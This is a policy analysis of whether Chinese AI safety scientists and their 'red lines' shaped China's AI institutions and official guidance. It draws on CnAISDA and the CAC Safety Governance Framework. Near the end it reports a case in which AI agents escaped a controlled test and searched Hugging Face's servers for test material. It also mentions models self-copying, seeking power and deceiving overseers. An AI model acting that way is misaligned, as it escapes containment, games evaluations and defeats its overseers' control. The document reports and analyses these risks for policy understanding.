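Company founders have recently had access to top leaders that most professors never get. In the weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi Jinping. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the leadership also invited other AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings, and that such attention can give executives a chance to influence the most important policymakers directly.

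The timing suggests that the leaders invited Liang because his company had built a model that could compete with the best American ones, and because they wanted growth and self-reliance. They would probably have asked him about chips, money and talent. Xi's letter to Yao was about similar goals, but Liang could discuss them in person and had a product to show.

Liang's access to the leadership also came with more state control over his company. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers, and some employees handed in their passports. Such access does not mean that the leadership does whatever founders or scientists ask.

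MIIT's research institutes have a less visible advantage, because they routinely advise the government. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tests AI models and has worked closely with CAC on regulation. The China Center for Information Industry Development, another MIIT body, provides research to the government and coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. It has little background in AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suspect that it joined CnAISDA to represent development interests and balance the members who worry about safety.

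Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed the Shanghai statement, work at one of these institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. They may be better placed than Yao to get a test for deception into a technical document. But their ministry's main task is to promote the industry, so they would have trouble recommending a measure that held back every Chinese developer.

The minister of state security has a more direct route to the leadership than any professor. He is a serving member of the government, and intelligence services exist to report threats to the leadership. In his essay of September 2026, he listed a threat to the political regime among the main risks of AI. A security official could favour strict control of advanced models for that reason alone, without having heard of the Beijing consensus. If China did restrict frontier AI, the signatories might get credit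 for a decision that the security services had brought about.

### What a post can prove

Singer and colleagues make a reasonable case for taking the signatories' positions seriously. Academics are among the main channels for policy ideas in China, and they often advise high-level Party leaders. Tsinghua is especially well placed because it combines technical expertise with international contacts and close links to government, and experts without such connections would find it much harder to be heard.

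But governments also award advisory posts as honours. *内蒙古自治区人民政府参事工作暂行办法* (2019), the Inner Mongolia government's rules for its own counsellors, requires candidates to have considerable social influence and a well-known name, as well as academic achievements and the ability to give advice. The State Council may weigh candidates differently, but these rules show that fame can be a formal qualification. Xue may have become a counsellor partly because he was already one of China's most prominent policy scholars, in which case his title is little evidence of how often anyone takes his advice.

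A counsellor may attend many meetings that are about subjects other than AI. Xue also works on crisis management, innovation policy and public administration. Advisers' private conversations with officials are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Xue has ever raised self-copying models with the premier. An adviser's biography also doesn't show whether officials follow the advice.

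Zeng's career shows why influence is hard to separate from selection. He joined the advisory board of a University of Cambridge project on AGI and its risks in 2018, and the science ministry put him on its governance committee the following year. The ministry may have wanted somebody who would raise such dangers, or it may equally have wanted a well-connected AI researcher and paid no attention to the Cambridge project. It chose him before the first of the international statements, so he didn't earn the seat by signing them.

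Xue also kept his position after signing the red lines in March 2024, and he still headed the ministry's committee in July 2026. The ministry evidently considers his views acceptable in an adviser, but it can still ignore his recommendations, especially since the committee's advice is not binding.

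## How the signatories founded China's counterpart to an AI safety institute

In February 2025, eight Chinese research bodies presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng had helped build it. They wanted a Chinese counterpart to the new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, and they got one with the government's support. This is the best-documented case of the signatories obtaining something from the state. But CnAISDA started with no visible budget, no staff of its own and no power over Chinese companies.

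The main account of its origins is the study by Singer and colleagues, which the Carnegie Endowment published four months after the launch. The researchers conducted dozens of interviews, which matter because the bargaining took place in private, and reviewed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. Their evidence is thinnest for the decisive months of late 2024, for which they report rumours and what Chinese stakeholders "seemed to be debating". They identify no official who approved the plan, and although they can show what the experts wanted and received, they have to infer why officials agreed.

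The Carnegie Endowment also works with some of the people in the study. It sent representatives to the Paris launch, and in July 2025 it co-hosted a workshop with Fu's and Xue's Tsinghua centres, according to Concordia AI, another host. These contacts probably helped the researchers get interviews, and may also have made them more generous about what the experts had achieved.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

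Chinese technical experts had discussed catastrophic risks from AI since at least the late 2010s, and some had built tests for them. One test, SALAD-Bench, checks whether a language model will help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks, among other dangers. But China had no official institution for this work.

In November 2023 Britain hosted governments at Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI models. It invited China despite fierce opposition, and a vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of Chinese academics, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). China, the United States and the other participants signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". During the summit Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes, government bodies that would test frontier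 models. The British institute planned to test, for example, whether a large language model could help a novice launch a cyberattack.

Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA to this meeting. The meeting introduced Chinese scientists and officials to a kind of institution they could copy, and well-connected academics saw a more formal way to work with foreign colleagues. But the government was already interested in AI diplomacy, and a few weeks earlier had launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of how it wanted the world to manage AI.

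The first sign that China would set up its own institute came in June 2024, at the Beijing Academy of AI's annual conference. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, spoke on a panel about AI safety, and several of the Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm for a Chinese institute. In July the Third Plenum called for an AI safety oversight system, which some observers took as a hint that an institute was coming.

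Rival groups then competed for the role. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, a Shanghai group launched in July, and Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance followed in September. Some websites claimed to represent the Chinese institute. At the United Nations that September, Zeng showed a slide mentioning a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA's Chinese name translates to exactly that, so either the plan was well advanced five months before the launch or the final body took its name from one of the bids.

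In November 2024 the US Commerce Department convened an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco. China was not among the ten founding members, though individual Chinese experts attended some of the meetings. DigiChina suggests three possible reasons: the Chinese bureaucracy may have moved too slowly, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

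CnAISDA's website was online by 6 February 2025, in English only and with many dead links, and the association launched on 11 February. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), Xue chaired the meeting and said that the association would implement the Global AI Governance Initiative and represent the Chinese side in talks with foreign institutes. Yao, Tang Jie, Tegmark and the director of an MIIT laboratory also spoke. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing had come to Paris for the summit, but the government delegation kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*.

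### Eight members and an unclear patron

| Member | Type of body | Signatories there |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Yao, Xue, Ya-Qin Zhang and others |
| Peking University | University | Yang Yaodong |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute | Zeng Yi |
| Beijing Academy of AI | Government-backed research centre | Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan |
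| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed laboratory | Lu Chaochao and others |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute | Yao |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | MIIT think tank | Wei Kai, Hu Naying |
| China Center for Information Industry Development | MIIT research body | none known |

Seven of the eight members employ at least one signatory. Wei and Hu signed the Shanghai statement five months after the launch, so membership may have led them to sign.

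CnAISDA's members keep their separate identities, so the government did not have to choose a winner among them. Zeng's Beijing institute and the Shanghai group are not members, but Zeng's employer is, and CnAISDA's website lists him as an expert. Canada, France and India have also built their institutes out of existing organisations. Britain created a new one, with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff or research team at CnAISDA, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Several members test AI models, but CnAISDA itself was not required to.

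CnAISDA's tie to the government is vague. Fu wrote that the association was "established with government support", and the organisers in Paris used almost the same phrase, without naming a ministry. Singer and colleagues thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the commission, said publicly that several institutions had founded CnAISDA with the government's support. Concordia AI calls this the first confirmation by an official. Huo's statement makes the guess about the commission more plausible, but it is still unclear who approved the plan and what the support consists of.

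The English name puts safety before development, while the Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. That may read too much into the difference, which could partly be careless translation, since the organisers' own English report of the launch uses both orders, with development first in the headline. Either way, having both words in the name suits Xi's frequent call to balance development and security.

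### What the founding document asks for

At the launch, CnAISDA presented an initiative with six proposals, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in English and Chinese. One calls on scientists and governments to establish a "scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" and to agree on early-warning thresholds for flagging any system that might cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's existence.

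Some passages of the initiative closely follow the IDAIS statements. Early-warning thresholds had appeared in the Venice statement five months earlier. The initiative also calls for the international community to know about the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or running, which is almost exactly what the Beijing signatories hoped to achieve through registration. Yao and Xue had signed both statements. Their ideas had therefore reached a text issued by a state-supported body, but this is only weak evidence that officials had adopted them, because the signatories themselves were leading the body.

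The initiative leaves out the demands that would have imposed a burden on anyone. It lists no red lines and sets no thresholds. It encourages countries to spend more on safety research but drops the Beijing figure of a third of research budgets. It does not mention registration and sets no penalty for countries that fail to comply. The United Nations would be the central forum, as Chinese diplomats prefer.

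The Chinese version is weaker still because it calls only for early warnings about dangerous systems, while the English text calls for early-warning "thresholds". With a threshold, a developer would know in advance which test result requires it to stop and take precautions, whereas a general promise to give warning leaves that decision until later.

### Fu Ying's defence of open models

Fu became the association's main public voice, although its website didn't mention her. On 10 February, the day before the launch, she appeared on a panel in Paris with Yoshua Bengio. She thanked him for the *International AI Safety Report* but called it "very, very long" and said she had not finished it, according to a BBC report cited in Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*.

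Fu and Bengio disagreed about open-source models. According to an account published by her Tsinghua centre, Fu accepted that open models carry risks but said that they help people find and fix security flaws quickly, and that they fit China's view that technology should benefit everyone. She was more worried about the opaque models of large companies in some other countries. Bengio feared that criminals would misuse open models, though he conceded that openness makes problems easier to discover.

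Two days later, Fu (2025) published *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* in the South China Morning Post. She complained that some countries were trying to shut down collaborative platforms. She presented CnAISDA as the equivalent of the foreign institutes and urged the leading AI powers to work together on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry, though she admitted that few people saw much promise in this. She ended by arguing for open models.

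Fu's argument works well for ordinary software flaws, which outsiders can find and report by examining a published model, but not for the dangers on the Beijing list. If an open model turns out to be able to help design a biological weapon, its developer cannot recall the copies people already have. In its own initiative, CnAISDA calls for the means to stop dangerous models from spreading, which is hardest to do with open models, the kind Fu was defending. Her position also suited Chinese industry, since many of the world's leading open-source developers are Chinese and DeepSeek had released R1 only weeks before.

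### Official backing or a seat in foreign talks

Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA "a significant victory" for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks. The founding document's mention of existential risk supports the view that these experts won official backing for their concern. Other governments were losing interest in such risks by then. France and India had announced their institutes in January 2025 without discussing whether advanced AI might be difficult to control, and in Paris the American vice president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Chinese officials could easily have approved a body that focused on fraud and bias. Apparently, the experts chose to include the gravest risks and officials allowed it.

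The other reading is that the state wanted to take part in foreign talks and the experts could represent it there. Singer and colleagues themselves think that this wish probably explains most of the government's support. The timing fits, because the association was launched about three months after the San Francisco meeting, which China did not attend. Xue's description of the association as a way to carry out the government's diplomatic initiative also fits. Its English-only website would be an odd choice if it meant to change Chinese companies' behaviour. Foreign scientists already knew and trusted Yao, Xue and Zeng, which made the three useful representatives whatever officials thought of their warnings.

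Both readings can describe the same bargain, in which the experts gained a recognised platform and the government gained representatives abroad while giving up very little and placing no duty on any Chinese developer. Approving CnAISDA was a state decision, but a small one. The rival bids suggest that the government would have found other candidates if the signatories had not been available. The signatories therefore probably had more influence over who would speak for China, and about which risks, than over whether China would have a counterpart.

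Zheng Nanning, who was not one of the founders, may also have warned China's leaders about losing control of AI. He lectured the Politburo in April 2025 and said that July that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI reports that he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of frontier AI.

Supporters of an international halt tend to prefer the first reading. MIRI lists CnAISDA among its promising signals from China, calls it the country's "own AI safety institute" and points to the fears of the association's leaders, which are well documented. But a government can let worried scientists represent it abroad without intending to restrict its companies, as the association's later record suggests.

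### Meetings, but no domestic power

CnAISDA's first major public event after Paris was a three-hour plenary at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus on AI safety. A vice mayor of Shanghai opened it, and the speakers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned about loss of control. Yu Xiaohui, the head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His warning may carry more weight in Beijing than a foreign guest's because he heads a ministry think tank. The association also released a revised set of voluntary company commitments at the session.

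After that summer, Singer, Elmgren and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website. They described it as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system", which was less than many observers had expected after the Third Plenum. Even engagement had become harder since March 2025, when the United States put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which prohibits American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. American organisations may still talk to its scientists, but it isn't clear how much technical detail they may share.

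A year later, on 18 July 2026, the association organised a closed-door workshop at the same conference. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including science officials from foreign embassies and members of delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. It doesn't say whether any of them came from a foreign safety institute, or claim that CnAISDA had joined the international network.

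The talks were more technical than those in Paris. Yao named misuse, loss of control over long-running tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks. He presented Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and automatic testing of frontier models. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a "maturity model" for AI safety capabilities. Participants discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards, so that a test in Shanghai would count in London.

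CnAISDA appears to have published little in its own name beyond the founding initiative, its website and the revised commitments. Its members do the research and testing. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology runs safety assessments and invited companies to register for the first round of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

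Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the 2026 conference, thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, he describes a growing division of labour in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds tools for testing models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute work out which risks to test for. On this view, CnAISDA's lack of laboratories matters less because other organisations in the network have them.

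But none of the testers is known to have a regulator's powers. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory could legally demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect a model's approval. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be judging its competitors. People close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin, who contributed to the same collection, that "safety" still mainly meant security and control of information.

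There is no sign that CnAISDA has gained any domestic authority either. The headlines of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, from May to October 2026 link new domestic guidance and warnings to the AI regulator and the standards committee TC260, and never mention CnAISDA. Headlines are weak evidence, but they are consistent with CnAISDA, which described its work in July 2026 as researching testing, promoting standards, and representing China in dialogue. Chinese developers would have to follow its standards only if a regulator such as CAC made them compulsory.

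## The red lines compared with Party and ministry documents

CAC has come closer than any other Chinese authority to adopting the red lines. Its Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024, names self-copying and power seeking among the dangers of future AI. But the Framework is only guidance, and it describes these behaviours without forbidding them. As far as the public record shows, no Party body or ministry has prohibited any of the five behaviours on the Beijing list, and senior leaders have mostly been vaguer than the Framework about what an AI system might do.

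### Five red lines and nine official texts

Chinese officials use "red line" for almost any firm legal limit, so the phrase alone doesn't show that they have read the Beijing consensus. At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, senior officials responsible for cyberspace and law called for legal "red lines and high lines" on AI, according to China Daily (2025). One of them, Vice-Minister of Justice Li Mingzheng, said AI must not deviate from the direction of human progress. A rule on deepfakes or stolen data could meet that standard. References to the specific behaviours listed in the consensus would be better evidence of its influence.

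The table compares the red lines with nine official documents and speeches. "Named as a risk" means that officials described the behaviour as a danger but did not forbid it. "Not reported", unlike "absent", means only that press accounts of the text do not mention the behaviour, so the full text may still include it.

| Text | Copying or improving itself | Power seeking | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Deceiving overseers | Nearest general wording |
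|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms, 2021 | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | AI under human control |
| Third Plenum decision and explainer, July 2024 | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | oversight of AI *anquan* |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | named as a risk | named as a risk | named as a risk | named as a risk | not reported | AI competing with humans for control |
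| Politburo session, April 2025 | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | unprecedented risks |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | named as a risk | named as a risk | named as a risk | named as a risk | not reported | preventing loss of control |
| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | AI under human control |
| Chen Yixin's essay, September 2026 | not reported | not reported | named as a risk | named as a risk | not reported | threats to political security |
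| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | technology outrunning human control |
| *Qiushi* article, November 2026 | named as a risk, on one reading | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | threat to human survival |

None of the 45 cells contains a prohibition. The entries on weapons and cyberattacks are also weak evidence of the scientists' influence. Version 1.0 warned that AI could help non-experts design nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and help attackers automate cyberattacks. The Beijing signatories had warned of both risks, but governments such as Britain's were already concerned about them in 2023.

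A warning about models that deceive their overseers would be much better evidence of the scientists' influence, because few officials worried about fraud or forbidden content would think of it themselves. Reuters summarised the loss-of-control passages in the first two versions of the Framework without mentioning such deception. If CAC later warned developers about models that cheat on safety tests, it would be worth finding out which experts had advised the drafters.

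### Human control before the Beijing consensus

Chinese officials called for human control of AI before scientists issued any of the international statements. The science ministry's expert committee, which included the later signatories Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, wrote in its 2021 ethical norms that people must be able to stop an AI system at any time and that AI must always remain under human control. Xi used the same phrase in July 2026, when he said that AI should "always remain under human control", Reuters reported.

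This is the closest match between Xi's words and anything the signatories worked on. It is weak evidence of influence, because a speechwriter could easily think of "human control" without consulting the norms. The phrase also can't have come from the Beijing consensus, because the committee used it three years before scientists agreed on that consensus.

The committee prohibited people from using AI to break the law or endanger national security. A company could obey both rules and still build a model able to copy itself, because the rules restrict how people use AI, while the red line on self-copying restricts what the system can do.

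The government's Global AI Governance Initiative also came before the first IDAIS statement, though by less than two weeks. The English text, 中国网信网's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), refers to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". In the Chinese text, the government asked countries to make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer, and to act together against terrorists and extremist forces. It also opposed the use of superior AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries. When a later document mentions controllability or terrorists, its drafters could have copied the language from this Chinese diplomatic text without needing a scientists' appeal.

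The same is true of the more conciliatory parts of the Beijing consensus. According to IDAIS, the signatories wanted multilateral institutions to share the benefits of AI broadly while keeping the most dangerous technologies from spreading. Chinese diplomats already wanted AI to serve the common welfare of humanity, so an official could praise those lines in March 2024 without changing position.

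The Third Plenum decision came four months after the Beijing meeting but shows no sign of its influence. Neither the Party leaders in the decision nor officials in the explainer named any AI behaviour they wanted to prevent. A Party decision on the whole economy has little room for such detail, so the omission doesn't mean that its drafters had rejected the scientists' warnings. Still, supporters of the red lines cannot cite the decision as an endorsement.

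### Self-copying and power seeking in Framework 1.0

Framework 1.0 followed in September 2024, and Reuters identifies it as the first Chinese framework with an explicit scenario for loss of control. The framework says it cannot be ruled out that a future AI system will obtain external resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek external power. Such a system might compete with humans for control.

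Two parts of this scenario, self-copying and power seeking, match the first and second red lines of the Beijing consensus, which was signed six months before the Framework appeared. No earlier official Chinese text is known to have listed the two together as dangers of AI. On timing and subject alone, the Framework is the best candidate for an official document that drew on the red lines.

The details match less well. The Beijing signatories prohibited systems that copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". CAC's drafters left out both conditions and, in the passage as Reuters describes it, self-improvement as well. The signatories limited their clause on power to systems that "unduly" gain it, while the drafters wrote of "external" power without that limit.

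The drafters also added the acquisition of external resources and self-awareness. The signatories may have regarded the first as part of power seeking, but they did not name it. The Beijing consensus is entirely about what systems do, and a model could copy itself to another computer without being aware of anything. A scientist adapting the consensus for CAC would have had little reason to add self-awareness, the most disputed idea in the passage. Zeng has talked about conscious superintelligence, so he is a possible source, but the idea is also common in science-fiction films.

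Under the Beijing consensus, a company would have to demonstrate that its model could not copy itself, and a regulator could stop the model if the company failed to do so. The Framework says only that officials think self-copying could one day be possible. It sets no test and names no result that would delay a release.

The wording could have come from several earlier texts. In March 2023 OpenAI reported on tests of whether GPT-4 could replicate itself and acquire resources, which the testers treated as a form of power seeking. Three of the four behaviours in CAC's scenario therefore appeared together in a widely read American document 18 months before the Framework. Chinese engineers trying to catch up with GPT-4 would have read it closely.

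Another possible source is the *Science* article of May 2024, which had four signatories among its co-authors. The article describes AI systems that acquire resources, influence decision-makers and copy themselves across servers to avoid human intervention. This description is closer to CAC's scenario than the Beijing consensus is. If the drafters took the passage from the signatories, they may well have taken it from the *Science* article rather than the red lines.

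The Bletchley declaration had also given officials a diplomatic reason to put extreme risks into domestic guidance, whichever text they used for the details.

Self-copying is a more distinctive idea than "safe and controllable", so its appearance in the Framework is some evidence that the scientists influenced it. But OpenAI's report is at least as likely a source. The scientists may have persuaded CAC to take the scenario seriously, or CAC's experts may have found it in the same foreign literature that the scientists were reading.

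### Who drafted the Framework

The standards committee TC260 published version 1.0 under CAC's guidance. CAC chose the national computer emergency response centre to lead version 2.0, and the centre worked with AI institutes, research bodies and companies. TC260 and the centre are both cybersecurity bodies, and neither belongs to CnAISDA. Reuters does not name anyone who wrote the passage on self-copying, and it is unclear whether any signatory saw a draft.

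At least one of the signatories' institutions, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, had the opportunity to take part. Wei Kai and Hu Naying work there, but they signed only in July 2025, ten months after version 1.0. If either of them helped with that version, they did so before publicly supporting any red lines, and their work on the Framework may have led them to sign rather than the other way round.

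CAC also published an expert interpretation of version 2.0 on its website. According to Reuters, the expert said one principle was meant to guard against risks "threatening human survival and development" and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose". These words are stronger than anything Reuters quotes from the Framework itself. CAC often publishes such commentaries to help companies understand a new text, so its editors must at least have considered the explanation acceptable.

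Reuters doesn't name this expert either. If it was Zeng or Xue, a signatory had explained the state's guidance to Chinese companies and given extinction as one of the reasons for it. That would be real uptake, though in an explanation of the guidance rather than in a rule. If it was an engineer with no connection to the appeals, that would suggest the concern had spread through CAC's expert circle without the signatories' help.

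### How the warning changed in versions 2.0 and 3.0

The September 2025 version describes a more dramatic scenario, in which AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. It also adds a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Loss of control had been only one entry in a list of risks, but under this principle developers and users should also actively prevent it.

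The Framework's reference to a leap brings it somewhat closer to the Beijing clause on self-improvement, because a system that rewrites itself might improve very fast. But the reference doesn't necessarily reflect a concern about self-improvement, since a leap could also come from a larger training run under full human supervision, which the red line would allow.

In July 2025 the signatories had declared in Shanghai that existing AI systems were already undermining their developers' controls, but the CAC's drafters still treated loss of control as a future danger. The drafters may have finished most of their work before the Shanghai meeting, or found the scientists' examples unconvincing.

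CAC first turned part of this concern into instructions in May 2026, when it and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside familiar problems such as poisoned data and software flaws. An agent that deletes the wrong files because it misunderstood an instruction would probably count. The agencies were dealing with products already on the market, and a company could follow their advice without testing whether a model can copy itself.

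Mint's account of version 3.0, published in September 2026, stresses the danger of technology moving beyond human control. The new version may well include the self-copying scenario, since CAC had no obvious reason to drop it. Three versions in three years suggest a continuing concern about loss of control, rather than a phrase added once for foreign readers. They don't show that the concern came from the signatories, and the Framework remained guidance throughout.

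### Did the CnAISDA group influence Xi?

Singer and colleagues suggest that Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 may reflect the thinking of CnAISDA's founders. Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. The dates are consistent with this suggestion, since CnAISDA had presented its founding document in Paris ten weeks earlier. If they are right, the signatories' ideas had reached officials much more senior than those at CAC.

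Xi also asked for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. This somewhat resembles the scientists' texts. They had written about emergency preparedness in Venice, and CnAISDA asked for early warnings about dangerous systems in its founding document. But Chinese emergency law has applied the same sequence to floods and epidemics since 2007. An official preparing Xi's remarks could have taken it from there, since the Third Plenum had already placed AI oversight next to food safety and biosafety.

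Most of the official summary is about development. In Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), it opens with Xi calling for nationwide mobilisation of resources, self-reliance and a focus on applications. In 2026, the state security minister also seems to have favoured development over catastrophic risk when he quoted Xi's remarks from the session. In Cowhig's translation, the sentence he chose is about advancing innovation, industry and the use of AI, improving regulation and keeping the initiative.

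The inference would be stronger if Xi had mentioned something specific to the group, such as red lines, thresholds or human extinction, but the summary contains none of these. The lecturer at the session was also not a signatory. Singer and colleagues present the link as a possibility, and the summary's wording gives little reason to claim more.

In his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi wanted authorities to pay close attention to the "intrinsic and derivative" risks of AI, according to Reuters. Version 2.0 of the Framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use and those that derive from its use. Xi's speechwriters apparently adopted two of CAC's categories, which would mean that language from a technical guidance document reached the general secretary within a year. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that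 they also adopted the scenario about self-copying.

In the same speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that he wanted to run both fast and steadily, and he again asked for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. The comparison suits a government that wants to control AI without slowing its development, and it would be hard to use in an appeal for a pause.

Two days later, a commentator on the website of *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, explained what the comparison meant. The commentator's examples of risk were biased algorithms, feeds that trap people in a single point of view, and misused data. The commentator argued that clear rules would give companies the confidence to invest, and that steadiness without speed was stagnation. The commentator did not read Xi's call for control as a warning about AI escaping its developers' control, as a reader who knew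 the Beijing consensus might have.

### The state security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that CAC runs. He put political security first. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen accused hostile forces of using generative AI to fabricate political rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and in large quantities. He also warned that foreign intelligence services could use AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information.

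On cyberattacks, Chen and the signatories were worried about similar systems. He named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, and wrote that attack and defence were becoming fully automated. But while the Beijing consensus called for a universal prohibition, Chen, as security minister, wanted China to protect its critical systems better and become self-reliant in key technologies, including advanced chips. China would then be better able to train powerful models of its own.

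Chen treated military uses in much the same way. Cowhig's summary lists the use of AI to create weapons among the essay's warnings but does not connect it to weapons of mass destruction in particular. According to Agence France-Presse, Chen also thought the recent war between the United States and Iran had shown that the side with better technology now has the advantage on the battlefield. An official who draws that lesson will be reluctant to stop at any level of capability unless rivals stop too.

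Agence France-Presse noted that Chen did not discuss existential risk or the need to slow development. His silence on slowing down proves little, because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a slower pace only the day before, and Chen had probably finished the essay by then. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no sign that the timing was coordinated.

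The essay's omission of existential risk is more significant. CAC's experts had been writing about AI that competes with humans for control since 2024, and CAC's magazine published the essay. Chen listed six risks and could have included that scenario. Bloomberg concluded that he saw the dangers mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry between states. On this evidence, the scenario had not become a standard part of how senior officials describe AI risk.

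Chen also warned that countries ahead in AI might use national security as a pretext for technology controls and monopolise industry standards. If American or European experts dominated the international audit that the Beijing consensus proposed for enforcing the red lines, he would have reason to see the threatened loss of market access as such a control.

### An "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

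The most alarming official wording so far appeared around 16 November 2026 in a *Qiushi* article, which warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The passage specifies the danger, which avoids the ambiguity of *anquan*.

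An intelligence explosion usually means that AI improves itself faster and faster until it far surpasses people, which would break the Beijing clause on self-improvement unless humans approved and assisted. But some Chinese readers take the Chinese term, 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. On that reading, *Qiushi* was warning about very rapid progress of any kind, as CAC's drafters had done with their "leap".

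jacquesthibs suggests that others may see the article as the journal's own view and not a change in policy, but names no one who does. There is a good case for this reading. *Qiushi* publishes Xi's speeches, which officials must study, but it also publishes articles by scholars and lesser officials that carry much less weight. The November article did not call for slowing down. It appeared three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, when a warning about shared dangers would have been useful to Chinese diplomats.

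The tone can vary widely between pieces from the same publisher. In June 2026 *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister journal, carried an article by Yang Jianlei, who described AI as a tool of production with no consciousness or moral judgement of its own. Yang blamed panic about machines replacing people on ignorance of the technology and feared that it could lead to strategic mistakes. A reader of that article alone might have concluded that the Party considered talk of AI escaping control to be superstition.

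Six weeks later the *Qiushi* website carried a very different piece, by Zhong Yan, about a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI agents in a controlled test were supposed to find security flaws without direct access to the internet. They escaped the test and searched Hugging Face's servers for material related to it. Zhong compared them to a student who runs out of an exam to look for the answers in the teacher's drawers.

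Zhong concluded that checking each of a system's answers is not enough, because the system can combine hundreds or thousands of harmless steps into a course of action its designers never imagined. This is close to the reasoning behind the red lines. Zhong also reported a growing view that loss of control was a real risk, no longer science fiction, and recommended clear limits on what agents may decide and do. But Zhong opposed refusing to develop AI and blamed the accident partly on America's preference for leaving AI to the market.

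Zhong's commentary also cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that people lose control of AI completely, warnings from Elon Musk, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the doubts of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. It does not mention Yao, Zeng or any other Chinese scientist. The signatories may have influenced it indirectly, because Hinton gave his estimate at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he also spoke at CnAISDA's session. But an American accident and the views of foreign experts explain most of the commentary.

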